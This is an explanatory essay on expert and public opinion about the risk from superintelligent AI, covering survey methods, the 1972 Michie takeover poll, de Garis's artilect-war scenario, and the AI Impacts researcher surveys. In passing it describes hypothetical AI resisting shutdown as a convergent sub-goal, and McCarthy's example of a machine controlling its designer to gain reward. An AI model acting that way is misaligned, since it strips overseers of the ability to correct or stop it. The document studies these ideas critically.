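# Public and expert opinion on the risks of superintelligent AI, and how scenario-based warnings have been received

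## The question, the terms and the ways of measuring opinion

Superintelligent AI means machines that would greatly exceed human ability in virtually every field. Nobody has built one, but several companies have said they intend to. Some researchers at such companies think the result could kill everyone, while other researchers put the chance of that at practically zero. Since 1972, academics and pollsters have asked how many people hold each view, first among computer scientists and later among forecasters and the general public. Writers have meanwhile tried to change those opinions, often with detailed stories of how the catastrophe might happen.

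Opinion carries unusual weight on this subject because there are no past cases from which to calculate the chance that AI will end humanity. Anyone estimating that chance has only arguments and other people's judgments to go on. Those judgments vary with how the question defines its terms, who answers it, and perhaps the form in which a warning reaches respondents.

### The terms

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, even if it plays far better than people, because it does only one thing.

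Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It roughly means AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, but more precise definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, lists eight in use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, means systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. On a definition that borrows its tests from psychology, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. Yet *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Daniela Amodei, president of the rival company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI.

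Anyone writing a questionnaire about advanced AI has to choose a term and define it, and two surveys on "AGI" may concern quite different machines. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the term AGI because it would have tied their survey to a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human, though one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. A later series of surveys kept the term but required the machine to outperform humans at every task. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used "AGI" for systems better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

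An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will, would be one way to lose that power. Some definitions are narrower. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, with a drastically smaller population for thousands of years; a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and a loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. The paper counts all but the last as existential. The broader definition also includes permanent AI rule under which people live comfortably, so someone who uses it should give a higher probability of existential catastrophe.

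P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has put his figure at 10% to 20% and also told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

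A p(doom) also means little without a time frame and a stated condition. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, which removes one of the main reasons for giving a low number. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside a laboratory can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

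### Why some expect catastrophe and others do not

Cappelen and colleagues set out the case for alarm in two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Those who accept the second premise expect the goals of such systems to conflict with human goals, if only because resources are scarce and people will try to control the systems. They also expect a system with almost any goal to protect itself, since it can achieve little once switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to share sub-goals. Others worry more about people misusing AI, such as a terrorist group using it to design a biological weapon. Optimists can reject the argument in four ways: the science may prove too hard, humanity may ban the research, powerful systems may turn out to have harmless goals, or people may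 manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered into two outlooks. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that has no drives of its own and that people can always turn off, while the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent, closer to a new species than to software.

The four escape routes also show how a reasonable person might build a p(doom), and why the results scatter so widely. Humanity perishes only if every route fails, so

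p(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄),

where each *s* is the chance that a route works, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each route a 70% chance arrives at a p(doom) of just under 1%. Someone who gives each a 30% chance arrives at 24%. A disagreement that looks moderate at every step has become a factor of thirty.

### Five things a survey can measure

Headlines about "concern over AI" can rest on any of five measurements, which are easy to confuse. One person's answers can point in different directions. An invented respondent, Marta, is a 41-year-old nurse.

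| What the pollster measures | A typical question | Marta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that AI causes human extinction this century? | 5% |
| Degree of worry | How worried are you about this: very, somewhat, not very, not at all? | Somewhat |
| Single greatest worry | Which of these AI dangers worries you most: misinformation, job losses, surveillance or extinction? | Misinformation |
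| Salience (rank against other problems) | Which issue matters most to your vote? | The cost of living |
| Choice of policy | Should companies pause work on superintelligence until scientists show it is safe? | Yes |

Marta's answers are consistent. She worries most about misinformation because she sees fake videos every week and expects more of them, although she thinks extinction would be far worse. She wants a pause because she would not board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and she can do without superintelligence. Paying her rent is a more pressing concern than AI. Yet from her answers alone, a newspaper could report that the public thinks extinction very unlikely, fears fake news more than killer machines, barely cares about AI, or wants superintelligence stopped.

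The question about Marta's greatest worry is a forced choice, meaning respondents must pick from stated alternatives. Their answers show which worry they rank first, but not how worried they are about each one. The tally would be the same whether extinction was a close second for Marta or a distant fourth.

Salience is the hardest of the five to pin down, because pollsters measure it in several ways. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig 2026), a Pew Research Center report, gives the share of voters who call each issue "very important" to their vote, and voters can give that answer for many issues. YouGov has people choose one issue from a full list; until June 2025, it first had them rate every issue and then choose among those they had rated equally. For AP-NORC's *2026*, a poll on priorities for the coming year, people named up to five issues in their own words.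 AI is less likely to come up this way, since no list reminds people of it. An issue can also rank low while rising quickly. In one 2026 ranking that Gizmodo reported, AI was 29th of 39 issues but had risen faster than any other.

A careful survey has separate questions about likelihood, concern and policy. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults that had them. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build AI at the level of human experts, and 64% called the chance that such systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to. At least 47% of the sample must therefore have held both opinions, which a poll with only one of the questions would have missed.

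### How to read the numbers

Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median, or middle answer when all are put in order, was 2040, while the mean, or average, was 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers raised the mean. Both figures exclude experts who answered "never". A few high answers can raise the mean p(doom) in the same way. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 84%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, so campaigners on either side can cite whichever figure suits them.

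The response rate is the share of people approached who answer. Field emailed 1,090 experts and about one in ten replied. A low rate can bias the results if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, and there is often reason to suspect they do. People who already worry about AI risk, for example, may be more willing to spend time on a questionnaire about it, a problem known as self-selection. The choice of whom to approach can also skew the results, even when the response rate is high. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 49% and 65% of the people at two sets of conferences, most of which they had organized or hosted, and those groups put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 18% and 24% on average. The average was 8% among the hundred most-cited AI authors, of whom 29% replied, and 6% among members of a Greek AI association, of whom 10% replied. The pooled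 average was 18%, largely because 115 of the 170 replies came from the conferences.

Polls of the public face the same trouble on a larger scale. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so a relatively small sample can represent a large population. But most people now ignore pollsters. In Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), Douglas Rivers of YouGov says a good response rate to a randomized poll is about 2%. The cheaper alternative is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for pay. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that three opt-in samples had on average about twice the error of three panels that recruit at random. Some opt-in respondents are bogus and click whatever is quickest. They distort figures for rare opinions the most,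 because a few careless clicks can double a small percentage. In 2023 an opt-in poll seemed to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, a result that was almost certainly wrong. Extreme answers about AI deserve the same suspicion. The margin of error reported with a poll, ±2.2 points for 2,000 people, covers only chance variation in who is selected and none of these problems.

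Wording can matter more than all of this. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 round of the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how respondents reacted to the wording. Half of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", and the figure is misleading without that condition. Before answering about superhuman AI, they had also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, so they were better informed than the public they represented.

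Surveys about AI can become outdated quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the researcher survey, the median date forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The AI systems respondents had in mind were changing too. Researchers who answered in the summer of 2022 had not yet seen ChatGPT. In December 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Two months later OpenAI described a new model as "instrumental in creating itself". In September 2026 Axios described "breathtaking leaps" within a single year in autonomy, hacking ability and the power to speed up AI research.

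### Warnings that tell a story

A scenario is a detailed, step-by-step story of how events might unfold, usually with dates. A scenario-based warning uses such a story to persuade people of a danger. It differs from the short statement that many prominent AI scientists signed in May 2023, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories endorsed a priority without saying how or when extinction might happen. An argument, like the one with two premises, makes definite claims that a critic can deny. A forecast attaches a probability or a date to a defined event, and can eventually be checked against what happens.

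A scenario is harder to judge right or wrong. It links dozens of specific events, and its author need not think the whole sequence likely. Each added detail makes the full story less probable, even if it makes the story more convincing to readers. Military planners deliberately work this way, preparing for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of AGI the same way. But when the dates in a published scenario pass without the events, its defenders can call it an illustration while its critics call it a failed prediction, and both may be able to quote the author. Many warnings also mix the forms, with a forecast inside the story or an argument behind it. Field tried to separate these forms by randomly assigning experts to different readings, including a summary of the case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell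 and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with an ordinary news article about AI as the baseline.

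## The 1972 takeover poll and Hugo de Garis's war scenario

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI took part in a poll on the future of their field. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Donald Michie, who directed a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature* in February 1973.

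According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary from a project that studies AI forecasts, almost all respondents thought human-level machines were at least 20 years away, and their answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. Most also expected success in building them to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

Michie did not report how the sixty-seven respondents were chosen, how many others ignored the questionnaire, or how many people skipped the takeover question. AI Impacts could not establish whether he had run the poll himself. The historian Rosamund Powell has since found in the archives that Michie had already handed out the same questionnaire at a conference that June, so at least the questions were his (*The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, 2023).

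Even a random sample of 67 people would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and nobody knows whether this one was random. The vague answer options are a bigger problem, because two people who both put the chance of takeover at 3% could reasonably choose different words, one "negligible" and the other "substantial". The question also asked about "ultimate" takeover without specifying a date. The poll shows that a sizable group of specialists took the possibility seriously half a century ago, but their answers can't be converted into a p(doom).

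### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

The June conference took place at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Michie originally planned it around "possible threats to man" from machine intelligence. Nine of the ten men who took part came from AI research or the computer industry. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie wanted as a "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

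The participants discussed several dangers that still seem relevant. People might lose control of complex systems because they could no longer understand them. The technology might help "political megalomaniacs", and countries might fall into "international cut-throat competition" over it. The group then signed a conclusion that called for no action and said the field needed more time to develop. Some participants thought it was too early even to speculate. Powell considers that disingenuous, since they had just spent several days speculating. He suspects that Michie was thinking about funding, because a government-backed review was about to steer British money away from his kind of research.

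In a letter to Michie that April, John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named AI in the 1950s, gave other reasons for waiting. He thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but that it might take five years or five hundred. He expected a machine that equaled a person to become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. But he doubted that machines would want freedom or power, because someone would have to program those motives into them, and he believed that people could devise adequate safeguards.

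McCarthy made an exception for systems that improve themselves in ways people do not understand. If a machine's task was to get its designer to press a reward button, he wrote, it might succeed more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He thought work of that kind was still too primitive to be dangerous. He also thought policy could wait, and that one of the first things to ask an intelligent machine would be what policy to adopt. He said of the conference, "We may just waste each other's time." He attended anyway, although a later history of AI states that he refused.

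McCarthy's views don't clearly match any one box on Michie's form. He expected superintelligence and could describe a way for it to go wrong, but saw no need to act yet. "Negligible" would fit if he was rating the risk with safeguards in place, and "substantial" might fit if he was rating it without them.

### The artilect war, step by step

Michie asked about machines taking power from people. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, predicted that people would first fight each other over whether to build the machines at all. He spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an "artificial brain" from evolved neural networks. He called the godlike machines that might follow "artilects", short for artificial intellects. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) already described the two hostile camps, and he kept the same basic plot for two decades. His 2008 conference paper,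 *The Artilect War*, gives a compact version.

The story begins with household robots that get smarter every year. A huge industry grows around them, and owners start to ask how smart the robots should be allowed to become. Three camps form and eventually become political parties. Cosmists want to build artilects, which they regard as the next step in evolution and worship almost as a religion. Terrans want to stop them, because an artilect might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope this will end the dispute, but Terrans see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, so the growing number of cyborgs brings conflict closer. Military rivalry makes it harder to halt development, since neither China nor the United States can risk letting the other build smarter robot soldiers.

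Assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories follow. The violence becomes a war because the Terrans can no longer win once artilects exist, so they must strike before then. They consider killing a few million Cosmists acceptable if it saves billions of people. They seize the world government that de Garis thinks likely by mid-century and begin a purge. The Cosmists have followed the same reasoning and armed themselves, and they hit back at once. Billions of people die at the hands of other people in what de Garis calls "gigadeath", which can happen without artilects harming anyone.

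As in nuclear strategy, a side that expects to be helpless after a deadline has a reason to attack before it, and its opponent has a reason to prepare. But this reasoning leads to mass killing only if nothing less would work. A movement strong enough to take over a world government could presumably close the factories and laboratories instead. In 1990 de Garis considered a ban, but he doubted that a world state able to enforce one would exist in time. He also considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects, but he feared that Terran politicians would reject this because the artilects might come back. By 2008 his scenario included a world government for the Terrans to capture, which weakens his earlier objection to a ban.

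### Where the billions come from

De Garis based his death toll on a graph of major wars, extending its trend to the late 21st century. The graph shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The calculation is easy to redo with his figures if we take 1815 and 1945 as the end points and 2090 as the date of the artilect war.

| How deaths grow between 1815 and 2090 | If the Second World War killed 50 million | If it killed 100 million |
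|---|---|---|
| By the same number each year (a straight line) | 105 million | 210 million |
| By the same percentage each year | 3.9 billion | 17 billion |

Only percentage growth produces a projected death toll in the billions. It also fits de Garis's data better than a straight line does. With the lower figure for the Second World War, percentage growth implies 22 million deaths in the First, close to his 20 million, while a straight line implies 40 million. But with the higher figure, percentage growth leads to a projected toll of about twice the number of people now alive. With so few data points, the projection is also very sensitive to each one. If the Napoleonic Wars had killed 4 million people instead of 1 million, the projected toll would fall from 3.9 billion to about 840 million.

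A worse problem is that de Garis chose three of the deadliest conflicts of their times and plotted nothing for the decades since 1945. On the same curve, a major war in 2026 would kill at least half a billion people, but no such war has happened, so nobody can check that figure. At best the curve indicates how deadly a major war would be if one broke out. It has no bearing on whether one will break out, or on AI, since it would give the same death toll for a war over water in 2090 as for a war over AI that year. De Garis had a much simpler reason to believe that a war could kill billions, because nuclear weapons already made that possible, as he had mentioned himself in 1990.

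De Garis's shorter-range forecasts also give little reason to trust his longer-range ones. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he expected to have a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile written around 2000 by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, described a robot kitten with that many neurons as still a plan, and short of money.

### The audience votes

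De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that they might one day decide to wipe humanity out. People could answer only yes or no. He wrote that the split was usually between 60/40 and 40/60.

If de Garis's account is accurate, many people voted to go ahead just after hearing about extinction and gigadeath, when a large majority against might have been expected. But he gave no dates, headcounts or individual results, and people who attend a talk about godlike machines don't represent the public well. They could also see how their neighbors were voting, since the vote was by show of hands. The question didn't specify the size of the risk, so some may have voted yes because they thought extinction was very unlikely, and others because they thought artilects were worth a high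 risk of it.

The votes also don't show whether the talk changed anyone's opinion, because de Garis did not report a vote beforehand. He may have frightened half the audience, or the audience may already have been split. His message was also mixed. In a draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) described feeling religious awe at the prospect of building godlike creatures and terror at what might follow.

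De Garis believed that such an even split would make the war "all the more divisive and bitter", and in a passage that den Otter (1999) quoted in *Artilects & stuff*, he called the war "almost inevitable". The votes do not support that prediction. Countries often divide evenly without fighting. Britain's 52% to 48% vote to leave the European Union was followed by years of bitter argument but no civil war. A vote does not measure how strongly people feel or whether they would kill for their side, and de Garis himself reported that most people were highly ambivalent, which ought to make them reluctant to fight. An even split may make a dispute harder to settle, because the losing side is large and can hope to win next time. But his first-strike argument does not depend on the split. If artilects are as dangerous as Terrans fear, a small group of Cosmists with a good laboratory is enough to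 give Terrans a reason to strike first.

De Garis's favorite historical parallel for the dispute he predicted was the one between capitalism and communism, which divided much of the world and gave both sides reasons to fear a first strike. The comparison is also awkward for him, because that conflict included many wars but never a nuclear war between the superpowers.

### The reception

Several futurists on the mailing lists of the late 1990s found the war hard to take seriously, even though they were used to talk of superhuman machines. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarized an interview de Garis had given to *Wired* and compared him with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also imagined advanced machines moving into space but expected them to leave Earth alone for a while. De Garis was then working on a brain of a million neurons, and Finney thought he had "a ways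 to go before his machines take over". Den Otter was more receptive. He agreed about the war and sided with the Terrans, "though it sounds a bit Luddite". A website apparently let people join either team, and de Garis seemed to be in charge of both.

In 2000 the Discovery Channel took the scenario to a much larger audience. De Garis spent three weeks filming, partly at a First World War cemetery in Ypres, for about ten minutes of screen time. He hoped it would reach several hundred million people. Moss (2000), in *Hugo de Garis*, described coming across the program at two in the morning and seeing nuclear bombs, human skulls and de Garis looking serious beside his machine. Yudkowsky (2000), who later became one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone, replied, "What planet did these guys grow up on?" and said that such projections seemed to have been picked for "dramatic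 impact".

Anders Sandberg, another futurist on the list, wrote that de Garis was exaggerating and might be worsening the problem he wanted to avoid, by "setting up a conflict beforehand" in a cartoonish way (quoted in Atkins, 2000, *Re: Hugo de Garis*). The worry is reasonable, since a person with mixed feelings about AI may start to defend a side once it has a name and an enemy. Sandberg had no evidence that this had happened, and he gave de Garis credit for at least thinking ahead. Goertzel similarly admired de Garis's courage but doubted there would be another world war, and thought that if one came it would be about religion, money or national pride.

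De Garis kept finding audiences. At a 2009 conference on AGI, he argued that the technology would lead to catastrophe, while J. Storrs Hall, the president of the Foresight Institute, argued that it would lead to utopia, according to IEET's *Debate on AGI*. The press often treated de Garis as entertainment. In *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, an interview for *Vice*, Bayley introduced his forecast that nearly everyone would die by saying it "sounds pretty interesting to us". When Danaylov (2012) interviewed him for *Hugo de Garis on AI*, de Garis was counting on Hollywood to make the issue mainstream by 2014. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the issue to a wide readership that year, but it did not use de Garis's division between Cosmists and Terrans.

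Some academics answered the argument itself. The philosopher Blay Whitby granted in *The possibility of robot domination* (2000) that a takeover was logically possible, even in the "more garishly described scenarios" of de Garis and others. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, another part of the same paper, Whitby denied that it was inevitable. Whitby argued that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies, so intelligence alone would not give robots power, and that nobody had explained why robots should want it. These are good objections to a robot uprising, but they only partly apply to the artilect war, which depends on Terrans fearing the robots rather than on robots wanting power. Whitby ended, in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, by asking for "a little more reason" and congratulating de Garis and two others on starting a public debate.

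Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, was surprised that so many educated people took takeover stories seriously and tried to explain why they were "silly". That December, the committee of Britain's largest AI society protested against Kevin Warwick, a professor who made similar predictions and was about to give a famous series of lectures for children. Writing for the committee, Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, asked for reasoned debate instead of "a series of tantalising stories" and assured readers that most AI researchers did not share such views. Colton cited no survey, and about half of those who answered Michie's poll had rated the risk of takeover as more than negligible.

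## Surveys of AI researchers

Colton claimed that most AI researchers did not share fears of a takeover, but had almost no data to support this. Müller and Bostrom's later list of notable polls in the field has none between Michie's and a conference vote in 2006. Since then, researchers have completed thousands of such questionnaires. The longest-running series, by AI Impacts, has reached its fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The researchers responded in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 the project's leader, Katja Grace, was still promising the results "soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the responses were at least ten months old before publication.

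In a newer survey about policy, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. But a researcher could want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks and give extinction little thought. The 2023 round of the AI Impacts series covers extinction more fully, and most of the arguments about these surveys concern that round.

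### From a conference vote to 20,000 invitations

The 2006 vote took place at a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years".

In a questionnaire sent out in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents put 52% on good outcomes and 31% on bad ones, including 18% on existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors were more hopeful, putting 60% on good outcomes and 21% on bad ones.

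The groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed apparently disagreed about what superintelligence would do, as well as about whether it was coming. Their forecasts of its arrival may therefore not fully explain why some worried more than others. The survey asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching the high-level stage. People at the AGI conferences gave a median of 90%, and also the highest average probability of catastrophe, 24%. Philosophers and theorists at another conference gave a median of 60%, close to the Greek AI association's 55%, but their average for catastrophe was 18%, compared with the association's 6%. These last two groups sent only 43 and 26 replies, so a few people could have produced much of that gap.

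AI Impacts began its series of surveys in 2016. It writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. The first round had 352 respondents and the 2022 round had 738. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts expanded from two conferences to six conferences and journals, wrote to about 20,000 people, offered a $50 payment, and got 2,778 replies.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The median was still 5% in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although between 2016 and 2023 the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, ChatGPT appeared, and famous scientists signed a statement about extinction. Opinion on the danger may have been that stable, or respondents may write 5% when they mean "unlikely,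 but I can't rule it out", in which case their concern could grow a good deal before the median moved.

### Four questions about catastrophe

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked nearly all respondents a question like Müller and Bostrom's about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. They also asked nearly all respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly assigned three versions of this second question to see whether small changes in wording would affect the answers.

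| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Who got the question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an "extremely bad" effect "(e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | Nearly all | 5% |
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | About half | 5% |
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | About a quarter | 10% |
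| Chance of extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |

The 10% median is odd because respondents asked about loss of control of AI ending humanity gave a higher median than those asked about AI advances ending humanity by any route. The first outcome is included in the second, so it can't be more likely.

The difference between the medians of 5% and 10% is smaller than it looks. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. A median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were that high, so the 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control question. If 2% of the people who answered that question had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when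 very few people change their answers. The loss-of-control question also named a cause, which may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

### Why the mean is three times the median

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who got the version of the question about "future AI advances" with no time limit. The mean is higher because the distribution is skewed. Answers can't go below 0%, but a worried respondent can answer 60% or 99%, which pulls the mean up.

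The mean answer was 16.2%, though half of the respondents said 5% or less. That half averaged at most 5%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27.4%. Someone who reads only that "researchers put the risk at 5%" would miss this difference.

The median and the mean are both legitimate. The median describes the typical researcher, while the mean suits a reader who has no idea which researchers are right and gives each of them equal weight. The median is better for a reader who suspects that the very high answers come from zeal or carelessness. The choice matters because most headlines in January 2024 used the median, 5%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 14.4%, the mean for the version of the question with the 100-year limit.

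In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the mean probability for the "extremely bad" outcome was only 9%, although the median was again 5%. The question format probably partly explains the lower mean, since respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes, two of them good, have less room for a very high number than those who fill in a single box.

The views of optimists and pessimists also overlapped. In the same round, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

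### Who answers and who refuses

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 results from people in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who already expect doom. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers, who get less email, and people keen to be heard. She also pointed out that it omitted the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited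 resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

Mitchell's guess about junior people has some support. In an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents (the h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work). It is less clear that a more junior sample would raise the estimates. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a low average estimate for catastrophe, but ordinary members of the Greek association gave a lower one.

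Grace answered the critics in the *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on their views about risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few sceptics could have quit when extinction came up. AI Impacts also compared groups that replied at different rates. Women took part about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate reduces the overall estimate.

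A comparison within the sample is more convincing evidence that people worried about AI risk did not produce the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" or "a little", which meant that the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5%, the same as everyone else's, and hardly any of them can have joined the survey out of strong concern about AI risk.

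This test can remove the enthusiasts, but it can't add the views of people like Dietterich who refused to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them included objections to the likely effects of such research. Grace writes that this could suggest that roughly a tenth of all non-respondents have such objections, but doubts the share is that high and expects that even a tenth would have only a small effect on the results. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to establish the share.

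Bias in who answered could make the typical researcher look more worried than they are, but it can't account for all the concern the survey found. At least half of the 2,704 people who rated AI's long-run effects, or about 1,350 researchers, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Even if all of the roughly 17,000 people who never replied consider that impossible, about 7% of everyone AI Impacts wrote to would still put the chance at 5% or higher.

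### Whether the guesses carry information

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk. He also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which many researchers do not accept. This objection applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the three versions of the extinction question, whose medians were at least as high.

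The complaint that respondents don't analyze the questions carefully is harder to answer, because the surveys contain many signs that people reply quickly. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Answers to the first format put an even chance 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, about 30 of the 170 respondents ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute to building such a machine, yet only two answered "never" when the next question asked for the year with a 10% chance of one.

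People's estimates of small probabilities may depend on how they are asked to answer. Grace discusses an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. If researchers respond in the same way, an answer of "5%" could reflect a belief that the chance is tiny. Grace replies that someone who had a tiny chance in mind and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the finding. The first reply is a good one, but it assumes that people have a number in mind before they see the answer box, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

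AI Impacts makes weaker claims about the numbers than the headlines did. Grace writes that individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average because they differ so much. Grace defends the surveys by pointing out that people used to say nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, which the surveys show is false. Governments also have to act on guesses about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are probably better than those of whichever official is making the decision. Rough answers are good enough for that purpose, but not for multiplying 5% by eight billion lives and comparing the result with the cost of a regulation.

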